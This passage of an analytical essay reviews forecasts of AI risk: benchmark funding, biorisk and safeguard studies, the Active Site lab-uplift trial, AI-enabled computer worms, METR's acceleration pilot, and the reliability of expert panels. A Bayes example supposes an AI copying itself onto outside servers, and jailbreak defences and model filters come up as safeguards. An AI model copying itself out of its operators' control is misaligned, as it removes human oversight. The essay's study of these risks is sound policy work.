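That agreement matters because, as the invented crux showed, two sides that expect the same scores can't expect the results to bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute later reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that both sides had expected scores that were too low, but that doesn't make the old benchmarks any better at separating their views.

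Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, credits the tournament with more influence than Open Philanthropy did in the request. He says that the tournament partly inspired the request, and that the institute heard that its findings had played a role in the programme's conception and launch. He mentions the agreement about benchmarks, which the request also cites, and the forecast that most existing benchmarks would probably be saturated within a few years. Rosenberg has an interest in showing that his institute's work matters, and he was passing on what others had said about a decision he didn't make. Open Philanthropy instead began the main text of the request with the surprisingly rapid progress of models like GPT-4, and it left the tournament out of its shorter overview of the programme.

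The timing and the people involved make his account plausible. The tournament ended a year before the request, and the follow-up six months before. Ezra Karger, who helped run both, commented on a draft. Javier Prieto, who had analysed Open Philanthropy's earlier forecasts, contributed ideas to the programme and commented on the conditional trees report.

The decision was also still open after both studies had finished. In September 2023 a staff member sent *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* to experienced AI safety workers, asking whether the project would do more good than harm. The sender expected the project to shorten the time until superhuman AI but thought it was still worth doing, because better benchmarks could convince people that such AI was close, if it was, and let safety precautions be tied to measured abilities. Open Philanthropy wrote in its request for proposals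 that it had considered the risk of speeding up AI and judged that the benefits outweighed it.

This case reaches "weighed in a decision" on the scale of use, higher than any earlier case. Open Philanthropy used the institute's findings in its argument for spending the money, and Rosenberg's account suggests that the findings weren't just citations added afterwards. There isn't enough evidence to say that they changed the decision. No public plan from before the tournament shows what Open Philanthropy would otherwise have funded, and rapid progress in AI might have led it to the same programme.

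The forecasts most clearly linked to the funding were baseline forecasts of benchmark scores. They were useful because the two sides agreed about them while disagreeing about extinction, which was clear without any conditional questions. Conditional forecasts contributed through the follow-up study, but they described how people would react to discoveries about AI. In the September survey, respondents judged whether the effect would be good or bad on balance if Open Philanthropy launched the programme. This came closest to a forecast of what the programme would do, but it didn't predict any particular outcome.

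Open Philanthropy hoped that the new benchmarks would bring people with very different views to "much greater agreement". The follow-up study gave it reason to expect less, since one of the best cruxes would close only about a twentieth of the gap. A programme of many benchmarks could close more of the gap than a single question, but the study didn't test how people would respond to several results together.

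Forecasting projects could not apply for this money, and Open Philanthropy named the tournament as an example of ineligible work. According to Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy awarded $2 million through a separate request for research on AI's effects before closing it. This included money for a panel of experts to forecast AI's capabilities and economic impact. *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* criticises the benchmark programme for giving at least two grants to professors who were building AI agents, because the grants could advance the abilities they were supposed to measure. One was a grant of $1,045,620 to Princeton University for a software engineering benchmark.

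Governments used some of the tests the programme funded. The British and American AI safety institutes ran LAB-Bench, which covers biology research, and Cybench, which covers hacking, on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Open Philanthropy's early 2025 *Request for Proposals* for a successor programme lists both as examples of benchmarks it had funded. By then Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched or beat humans in two of LAB-Bench's five categories, and Open Philanthropy was asking for tasks that would take world-class experts days.

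## Forecasts of biological risk and safeguards, 2025 to 2026

In its early studies, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for warning signs of an AI catastrophe and left prevention for later. In 2025 it turned to prevention and to a narrower danger than extinction, a human-caused epidemic. Bridget Williams and colleagues asked a panel how much large language models (the technology behind chatbots) might raise the risk of such an epidemic, and how much of the increase safeguards could remove. They published the results that July in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*.

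### Risk with and without safeguards

The panel consisted of 46 domain experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then considered 13 scenarios in which AI had reached some stated ability by early 2026, and some safeguards that might be in place. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the study, gives the median expert's answers:

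| Assumed condition | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline forecast) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

Under the combined safeguards, governments would require developers to keep the weights of frontier models private, developers would defend against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules), and major economies would require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders.

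The superforecasters and experts gave similar answers about AI abilities. In the institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts had put the risk of extinction about eight times as high as superforecasters did. The two groups may have agreed more this time because the questions concerned a near date and a more familiar kind of disaster.

The median forecast rose more when experts assumed that an AI system did well on a written test than when they assumed that half of non-experts could make a virus, even though the test result is a much weaker sign of danger. The difference is small and could be noise, but some experts may have imagined that a system able to pass the test would have many other dangerous abilities too, and forecast the combined effect of them all.

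### From probabilities to costs and benefits

An official who wanted to know what the safeguards were worth could start with the fall from 1.25 to 0.4 percent, which is 0.85 percentage points. Every epidemic in the forecast kills at least 100,000 people, so the safeguards would prevent at least

0.0085 × 100,000 = 850 expected deaths a year.

To compare that with the cost of the safeguards, she needs a dollar value for each death. Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) equates 12,000 expected deaths a year with about $100 billion, or $8.3 million each. At that value, the safeguards would be worth about $7 billion a year, so a package that cost the world $2 billion would be well worth it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) equates 100,000 deaths with $220 billion of damage, or $2.2 million each. At that lower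 value, the benefit would be $1.9 billion, slightly less than the package's cost.

The size of the epidemic matters even more. The survey's threshold was 100,000 deaths, but Righetti's central estimate for an epidemic started by a lone attacker is 2.5 million. If that is the typical size, the safeguards would prevent about 21,000 expected deaths a year. But the calculation assumes that AI has already given half of non-experts a dangerous skill. An official who thinks there is a 10 percent chance of this by 2028 can count only a tenth of the benefit, plus any benefit the safeguards would have if AI is less dangerous than that.

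Subtracting one median from another can also mislead her. Suppose, with invented answers, that the panel had only three experts:

| Expert | Risk without safeguards | Risk with safeguards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1 points |
| B | 1.25% | 1.2% | 0.05 points |
| C | 5% | 0.3% | 4.7 points |

The median risks are 1.25 and 0.4 percent, as in the real study, but two of the three experts think the safeguards do almost nothing. The median reduction is 0.1 points, or 100 deaths a year at the minimum size, while the average reduction is 1.6 points, or 1,600 deaths. Expected deaths are an average, so the average reduction is closer to the figure needed for a cost-benefit estimate, but it comes almost entirely from expert C. The official should ask for each expert's pair of answers and check whether her decision depends on only one or two experts.

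A minister also has to check that she can bring about the forecast's condition. The 0.4 percent forecast assumes the entire package, in several countries, so a minister who can pass only a national screening law shouldn't credit it with the full 0.85 points. OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss a month after the study came out, though it was weaker than the company's best models. In the United States, according to Harvard's Belfer Center, existing screening frameworks don't bind all private suppliers of synthetic DNA. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, describes the first serious bipartisan bill to make screening mandatory. The condition for the 0.4 percent forecast won't be met until laws like that are in force.

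### A threshold that AI had already passed

When the researchers saw how much the virology test mattered to the forecasts, they worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to see how current AI would do on it. OpenAI's o3 matched the best of five teams of virologists. The median participant had expected this to happen after 2030. The institute thought AI had probably also reached another listed ability, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

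Officials no longer had to estimate the chance that AI would pass the test, because it already had. The 0.3 percent baseline came from forecasters who mostly believed that such an AI system was at least five years away. Taken literally, their answers implied that the risk was now 1.5 percent, five times the baseline.

One reason not to take these forecasts literally is that someone who expects AI to pass a test in 2032 probably imagines a 2032 model passing it, with better planning, fewer errors and more skill at teaching beginners. If a 2025 model passes, she learns that AI is ahead of schedule, but also that the test is easier than she thought and is weaker evidence of those other abilities. Her forecast should rise, though perhaps not all the way to 1.5 percent. The study's question was about a test result, but an official needs to know what people can do with the model that passed.

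### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on laboratory tasks that modelled part of the work of producing a virus. The main measure was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks.

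While the trial was under way, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions of the result. It also wanted forecasters to state in advance how different results would change their estimates of biological risk. The institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, and Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared their median predictions with what happened:

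| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double beginners' success rate in the lab, but it made no significant difference. The July panel had underestimated how soon AI would pass a virology test. Together, the two errors suggest that the test was a worse indicator of practical danger than people had assumed.

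Parry and colleagues conclude that superforecasters were more accurate than the experts, though they warn that the groups were small and the differences noisy. The superforecasters were closer on the success rates. But a policymaker may care more about how much AI multiplies success, and by that measure the virologists' medians, which imply an increase of a third, were closer than the superforecasters', which imply a doubling. The virologists' main mistake was to overestimate how easy the tasks were.

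The trial's result is uncertain because only four people in the AI group and five in the other completed the core tasks. By the usual statistical standard, the result is compatible with AI having reduced the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish. Mid-2025 models probably helped beginners a little but didn't turn many of them into competent virologists.

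#### How the result changed the forecasts

Before the forecasters knew the result, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3 percent. An outbreak counted as major if it killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage, whether it began with an accident or an attack. A quarter of the forecasters said 1 percent or more, and another quarter said 0.005 percent or less. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2 percent.

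This survey's starting median was the same as the July panel's baseline, even though the institute ran the survey after o3 had passed the virology test. If the July panel's conditional forecast were a good guide to how people react to that news, the median should have been nearer 1.5 percent. The comparison is imperfect because the panels had different mixes of people and some of the forecasters may not have heard about o3. Even so, it suggests that people's answers about a hypothetical discovery may not predict how much they will change their forecasts when the discovery is actually made.

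The forecasters revised their predictions slightly after the trial, which was reasonable because the trial was small and tested models that would soon be out of date. They also agreed with one another more in the second survey, but they had seen each other's predictions as well as the result, so the trial can't be credited with all of the increase in agreement.

Parry and colleagues then asked forecasters about a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25 percent of the AI group and 5 percent of the other group succeeded, the forecasters' median estimate of the risk was 0.7 percent. But they expected a lower success rate in the AI group, with a median prediction of 7 percent in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030.

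#### A rule set before the result

Answers like these are unusually easy to use in a decision. Suppose an official is considering a safeguard that would halve the risk of an outbreak and cost $2 billion a year (both figures are invented). At Righetti's figure of $8.3 million per death, an outbreak that meets the definition would cost at least $830 billion.

| Success rate with AI | Median outbreak risk | Minimum value of halving it, per year |
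|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | $1.2 billion |
| 25% | 0.7% | $2.9 billion |
| 50% | 1.3% | $5.4 billion |

On these minimum values, she should buy the safeguard if a quarter of the AI group succeeds, but not if only a twentieth does. Stating this rule before the trial starts protects her from the blame that makes officials wary of probabilities, because she can show that she set it without knowing which choice it would lead to. If she would make the same choice in every row, the trial is not worth paying for.

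Somebody can also check the condition within months. Active Site's result immediately showed which forecasters understood the laboratory part of the problem. Because the trial assigned access to AI at random, it measured a causal effect. An official doesn't have to wonder whether the people with AI were more able to begin with, as she would with most conditional pairs.

The weak part of the calculation is the claim that the safeguard would halve the risk. The trial used models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so it measured how much AI could help a beginner if safeguards failed. A third group using the ordinary public models would have shown how much those filters limit that help. This would have tested part of the July study's safeguard package, whose estimated effect so far rests entirely on judgment.

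A new trial might well give a different result. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study for SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with AI. It found that the 2025 models had often given bad advice, and that 2026 models no longer made several of the most damaging mistakes. Many failures that had looked like a lack of hands-on skill had begun with a wrong choice in planning. The forecasters did not have this evidence when they made their 7 percent prediction for 2026, which now looks too low.

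### Computer worms and cybercrime

In 2025 the institute applied the same approach to hacking when it helped run a small pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters. The survey was for GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report on self-spreading programs that destroy data. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page dates the report to July 2026 and credits it to John Halstead and Luca Righetti. In the scenario where AI could help attackers build such worms, the estimated risk roughly tripled, and median expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

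The cyber forecasts were less useful than the biological ones for choosing safeguards, because the experts disagreed about which release and safeguard policies would reduce the risk most. GovAI concluded that companies should test their models for this ability and consider safeguards if it appears. That is a sensible use of the numbers, since a test can be worth running even when nobody knows the best response to a bad result. But the forecasts would be little help to a company choosing between a limited release and better filters.

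The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel on AI has also made conditional forecasts of cybercrime. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert expected losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The FBI counted nearly $21 billion in 2025. A police force or an insurer could use these forecasts in planning. They don't estimate how much any safeguard would reduce losses, because they are conditional on the pace of AI progress, which no agency can choose by itself.

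Since September 2026, the institute has also published forecasts by AI models. Its dashboard shows the median of four models' forecasts for risks including human-caused epidemics and cyber incidents, and how these forecasts change with the abilities of the best AI. An accompanying paper adds preliminary forecasts for different policies. The institute can easily ask the models about every safeguard separately, which would be tedious for a panel of virologists. It argues that the answers can be trusted because an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July.

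That record is good evidence of general forecasting skill, but weaker evidence of skill at forecasting rare disasters. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), an account of a technical workshop, describes checking AI-generated risk estimates against real outcomes as an unresolved problem, and notes that human expert groups disagree too much to provide a firm standard. OpenAI and Anthropic made all four models on the dashboard at its launch, so either company would have a conflict of interest if it cited the dashboard in a safety decision, because it would be relying partly on its own models' risk estimates.

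### Who has cited the forecasts

Righetti's report contains the most direct link between the biological forecasts and a written company policy. He used expert interviews, historical cases and a forecasting survey to build a model of attacks by individuals or very small groups. He then asked what would happen if AI gave another 10 percent of science and engineering graduates the necessary laboratory skill and also helped with planning. He estimated that, without further safeguards, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

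That increase amounts to about $100 billion in harm, which Righetti says would meet the definition of "severe harm" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It would also move the risk into a more serious category under a scheme like the British government's National Risk Register. His conclusion about OpenAI's threshold is fragile, though. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates of the increase were 6,000 deaths, or about $50 billion. Righetti's 90 percent range for the total was 1,200 to 305,000 deaths.

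The citation also runs in the wrong direction to count as use. Righetti applied OpenAI's and the British government's standards to his estimates. That doesn't show that either of them used the estimates to set a standard or make a decision. If OpenAI did adopt his approach, the Active Site trial would be close to the kind of evidence it needed, since his threshold is itself the result of a randomised trial. The 2025 result wouldn't clearly settle the matter, because the top of its statistical range allows for an increase of roughly 11 percentage points. (Righetti is an author of the trial paper as well as the worm report, so these projects are less independent of one another than their different publishers suggest.)

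AI companies helped fund the Active Site trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, which shows that they wanted the experimental result. Their funding is not evidence that they asked for the forecasts or that the result changed any company's safeguards. Active Site requested the forecasts, but it evaluates AI and has no power over releases or laws, so its request doesn't count as a documented use by a decision maker.

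European regulation gives companies a reason to want such estimates. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* notes that the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers lists help with large-scale cyberattacks among the risks developers must assess and reduce. A company could cite the worm forecasts in such an assessment, but the requirement is not evidence that any company has done so. The American screening bill would implement part of the July study's safeguard package, but the case for screening doesn't depend on that study, and there is no public evidence that the forecasts influenced the bill.

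No company safety policy, system card or government paper is publicly known to cite any of these biological or cyber forecasts as a reason for a decision. The institute says it has privately informed companies' safety policies, but outsiders can't check that claim. One sentence in a system card would be enough public evidence if it named the forecast and the safeguard that the company adopted or rejected because of it. OpenAI has already written nearly that much about its tests of gpt-oss.

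## Small panels and distrust of forecasters' assumptions, 2025 to 2026

A company that cites a forecast in a safety document also has to defend its choice of forecasters. Critics can object that the forecasters were too few or started from assumptions about AI that the critics don't share. Both objections apply to a pilot survey that the AI evaluation group METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute and published in August 2025.

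### The METR pilot

METR measures how well AI systems can do AI research. People disagree about what high scores would mean, because automating research might speed up AI progress enormously or hardly at all. METR therefore asked eight domain experts and ten superforecasters how their forecasts would change if AI reached various levels of research ability by 2027.

The main question was whether, before 2029, AI would progress at least three times as fast as it did between 2018 and 2024. METR measured progress in "effective compute", which treats better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. With a threefold acceleration, effective compute would rise as much in two years as it did in those six. For example, if it grew tenfold a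 year from 2018 to 2024 (an invented figure), or a millionfold in total, it would now have to grow a thousandfold a year to match that increase in two years.

These were the median forecasts:

| Chance of a threefold acceleration | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 20% | 8% |
| If AI beats human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects | 20.5% | 18% |

METR concluded that finding out whether AI can compete with humans on such projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. By the median forecasts, this is true only if AI succeeds. Suppose both groups gave it a 40 percent chance of success (another invented figure). To be consistent with their baselines, the experts would have to put the probability of acceleration at about 19.7 percent if AI fails, and the superforecasters at 1.3 percent. The gap of 12 percentage points would shrink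 to 2.5 if AI succeeded but grow to about 18 if it failed, so the average gap, weighted by the chance of each outcome, would still be 12.

It is also odd that the condition hardly changed the experts' median forecast. They may have already expected AI to win at month-long projects, so assuming it told them little. Both groups said they ignored high scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of day-long machine learning tasks, because they already expected them. But individual forecasts could also have changed without affecting the median. With eight answers, the median is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth, so the three experts with the highest forecasts could all have doubled them and left it the same.

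METR also asked about four extreme events that would be signs of upheaval, including disasters on the scale of COVID and a doubling or halving of world energy consumption within a year. The superforecasters' median forecast was below 0.5 percent for every event, and the experts' was above 18 percent. Both groups gave higher forecasts when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but their forecasts stayed far apart.

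Their written reasons help explain this. The experts mostly took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to transform energy use. The superforecasters disagreed among themselves about whether it meant AGI, and thought that physical limits and human intervention would prevent the extreme outcomes. So the groups were partly forecasting different futures, even though METR had given them the same condition.

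METR used the forecasts to plan research when it decided to look into this disagreement before running a larger survey. No AI company or government is publicly known to have cited the pilot as a reason for a decision.

### What a panel of eight can support

Suppose the eight experts were independent random draws from all the experts METR might have asked. Each would be equally likely to fall above or below the median of that whole population, like a coin toss. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns. The population median lies outside the range from the second-lowest to the second-highest answer only if no more than one expert falls on one side of it. That happens in 9 patterns for each side, so the range contains the population median with probability

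1 − 18 ÷ 256 ≈ 93%.

The range can be very wide. For example, eight invented answers of 1, 5, 10, 15, 25, 40, 60 and 90 percent have a median of 20 percent, but they show only that the population median is probably between 5 and 60 percent. A company that would delay a release at 30 percent couldn't tell from this panel whether the population median was above or below that threshold. With 32 experts, the population median would lie between the 11th-lowest and 11th-highest answers about 95 percent of the time, which usually gives a much narrower range.

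METR invited people with technical experience in AI research or experience forecasting AI progress, and all eight participants had some experience forecasting AI trends. People who choose to forecast AI trends probably think those trends matter a great deal, and METR says the group doesn't represent AI experts in general. People in a small field also read one another's work, so the eight participants may provide fewer than eight independent opinions. Inviting 80 people in the same way would reduce the random error but not the selection bias.

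Other conditional forecasts about AI have come from groups of similar size. For example, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues had nine cybersecurity experts estimate how the risk from one kind of attack would change with AI's scores on hacking tests.

| Subject of the conditional forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|
| Warning signs of extinction (the conditional trees study) | 8 superforecasters, and 4 to 6 experts on each question |
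| Cruxes about AI risk (the 2023 adversarial collaboration) | 22, in two groups of 11 |
| Acceleration of AI progress (the METR pilot) | 8 experts and 10 superforecasters |
| Cyber risk at different AI test scores | 9 experts |
| Epidemics and safeguards | 46 experts and 22 superforecasters |
| Epidemic risk after the Active Site trial | 77 |

Baseline questions on public platforms can attract more people without anyone recruiting a panel. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), 67 people made 327 forecasts. Their final forecast was 4 percent, and no such attack happened before the deadline. But those 67 people chose to answer the question, so they weren't a random sample either.

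Panels stay small partly because the work is slow. Each new condition requires forecasters to think through at least one more probability for every outcome.

A panel of eight is still better than a single adviser. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. Even if a small panel doesn't represent any wider group, it can also expose badly worded questions, as METR's did, and supply arguments the decision-maker hadn't considered.

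METR's small sample probably doesn't explain the gap on extreme events, because the institute found a similar split between experts and superforecasters in its 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants. The size of the gap is much less certain. METR warns that some of its summary figures are fragile because individual answers to several questions differed by factors of hundreds or more.

### How priors can outweigh evidence

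A bigger panel wouldn't help a reader who distrusts the forecasters' priors. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows why. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence favours the outcome. Suppose an AI system copies itself onto outside servers, and a sceptic and a worried expert agree that this is five times as likely in a world heading for an AI catastrophe as in one that isn't. The ratio is then 5 for both.

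| | Sceptic | Worried expert |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.1% | 20% |
| Odds before | 1 to 999 | 1 to 4 |
| Odds after | 5 to 999 | 5 to 4 |
| New probability | 0.5% | 56% |

The two experts agree entirely about the evidence, yet the gap between their risk estimates has grown from 20 to 55 percentage points. Suppose a regulator would suspend the system at any risk above 5 percent. The incident matters to both experts, but it doesn't change their advice, because the worried one would have advised suspension before it happened and the sceptic still advises against it.

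The sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 250 to reach the expert's original 20 percent, or between three and four independent findings, each as strong as the self-copying incident. Priors this far apart are realistic, because the Forecasting Research Institute recorded medians of 0.12 percent for the sceptics and 20 percent for the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration.

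In METR's pilot, assuming faster AI progress raised both groups' forecasts of extreme events by similar proportions, but the superforecasters had started so low that theirs barely rose in percentage points. On acceleration itself, the groups disagreed about how informative AI's success at month-long projects would be, but ended up with nearly the same forecast.

An official who rejects a panel's prior can still apply the panel's update to her own. The superforecasters' move from 8 to 18 percent multiplies the odds of acceleration by about 2.5. If she starts at 30 percent, the same factor takes her to 52 percent. The experts' factor was only 1.03, which would take her to 31 percent. She has to choose the group whose reaction is closer to her own, and the superforecasters' factor suits her only if she would be about as surprised as they were to see AI win at month-long projects.

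Distrust of this kind was one reason why Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the superforecasters who had reviewed his argument.

### Do superforecasters underrate AI?

Some people who expect AI to advance quickly think superforecasters underestimate its progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with what happened over the next 18 months. He concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did better but were also too cautious. Todd has argued since early 2025 that AGI may arrive by 2030, so he has a side in this dispute, though he also reports his own mistakes.

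The best test with named groups and dated probabilities is the 2022 tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Four of them were about what AI would achieve: scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a reading test), and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

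| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on every row, though they too gave each result less than an even chance. A reader who starts with no preference between the groups on questions about AI can use Bayes' rule to work out how much more to trust the experts. If the four results were independent, she would multiply the four ratios between the groups' probabilities and favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If the results amount to a single surprise, she would favour the experts by only about 2.5 to 1. The results were related, since anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to miss all four. The right odds are therefore somewhere between the two figures, which is a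 good reason to give experts more weight on the speed of AI progress.

Forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions is a poor reason to adopt their estimates of catastrophe. Among the tournament's participants, the institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risk. The short-range results therefore gave no reason to trust participants who expected extinction from AI more than those who dismissed it, or the reverse.

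Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups expected green hydrogen to be cheaper by 2024 than it was, and far more carbon dioxide to be captured from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about every technology. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. A government could apply those rules for almost nothing, but a trend line doesn't show what would happen if the government changed its policy, so it can't replace a conditional forecast.

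Experts have been wrong about AI developments by much more than they were in the tournament. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers whose median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one that year.

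Superforecasters were the most optimistic group on at least one AI question, in which the institute asked when AI would beat their score on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting accuracy. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the medians as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Some superforecasters expected an early AI win because they thought the test's many questions on weather, sport and finance favoured machines. The superforecasters' median was still more accurate than the experts', since the institute judged in July 2026 that several AI systems had probably matched the superforecasters' score.

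### Do forecasters share the AI safety community's assumptions?

A reader who thinks the danger from AI is exaggerated may instead distrust the panels for being too worried. This complaint has some basis in how organisers chose their experts. People in effective altruism referred the concerned side of the adversarial collaboration, and the experts in the conditional trees study were all worried about AI. A minister who sees a figure for "experts" in a report of such a study could easily mistake it for the opinion of AI researchers in general.

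The complaint applies much less to whole panels, because most also include superforecasters, who are often far more sceptical. An official who worries about shared assumptions can look at the superforecasters' answers separately.

Forecasts for 2025 test people who do hold many of the AI safety community's assumptions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people made predictions for the end of that year. The organisers had recruited them mainly through social media and a newsletter. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

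| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 is the human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard maths | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
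| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Only two of these forecasters' numbers were too high, those for software problems and public concern. If the forecasters had been caught up in hype, most of them should have been. They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers from medium to high, which it did. That rating is OpenAI's own judgment of what its models could help people do, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment such as the Active Site trial, which found no significant benefit for novices.

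None of the survey's questions was about whether powerful AI would turn against people, so the results don't show that the forecasters are right to believe AI is likely to end in disaster. They also don't resolve the disagreement about dates, because respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Epoch AI points out that someone can predict rapid improvement on benchmarks and still think benchmarks are a poor guide to when AI will replace human workers.

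The people who use forecasts may be a narrower group than the people who make them. Alexander thinks it is hard to get politicians to take forecasts seriously, but easy with rationalists (a community interested in careful reasoning, many of whom worry about AI) and effective altruists, who are heavily involved in AI safety. If he is right, the people most willing to act on a forecast already share many of the concerned experts' assumptions, so their use of it may do little to persuade others to trust it.

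### Mixed panels and selection by track record

The simplest response to both complaints is to recruit people with different views and publish each group's answers separately. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. If an official's preferred policy looks sensible under every group's forecasts, she doesn't have to decide whose starting assumptions are right.

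But variety among forecasters can't correct a badly framed question. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, objected that panellists had to choose between scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, even if they expected a future unlike all three. The objection also matters for conditional forecasts, because the institute's cybercrime estimates depend on whether AI progress is slow or rapid.

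Another criticism concerned how the Forecasting Research Institute had turned its panel's answers into probabilities. According to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it had confused a prediction about other people's judgments with a forecast of the event. Someone who expects 30 percent of her fellow panellists to choose "rapid progress" in 2030 isn't necessarily giving rapid progress a 30 percent chance. She may be quite sure how AI will develop and expect the others to disagree about what to call it. The institute revised its report.

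It could also select forecasters by their accuracy on AI questions instead of on elections and wars. This might reveal a lot, because superforecasters disagree about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the quarter of superforecasters with the highest forecasts expected AI to score at least 60 percent on a hard programming test, LiveCodeBench Pro, by 2030. Todd reports that AI had reached 53 percent by the end of 2025. The institute plans to identify the most accurate forecasters on questions like this and see what they believe about other subjects.

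Choosing forecasters by their scores can favour people whose assumptions happened to suit the period tested. Suppose 100 forecasters are equally skilled, but 50 habitually expect fast progress in AI and 50 expect slow progress. After a year of fast progress, nearly all of the best scores will belong to the first 50. An organiser who picks the top 20 will get a panel made up almost entirely of people who expect fast progress, though they are no more skilled than the others. If progress then slows, they will do badly. Testing forecasters over several years, and on AI questions whose answers don't all depend on the speed of progress, would reduce the problem.

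### Simulated experts

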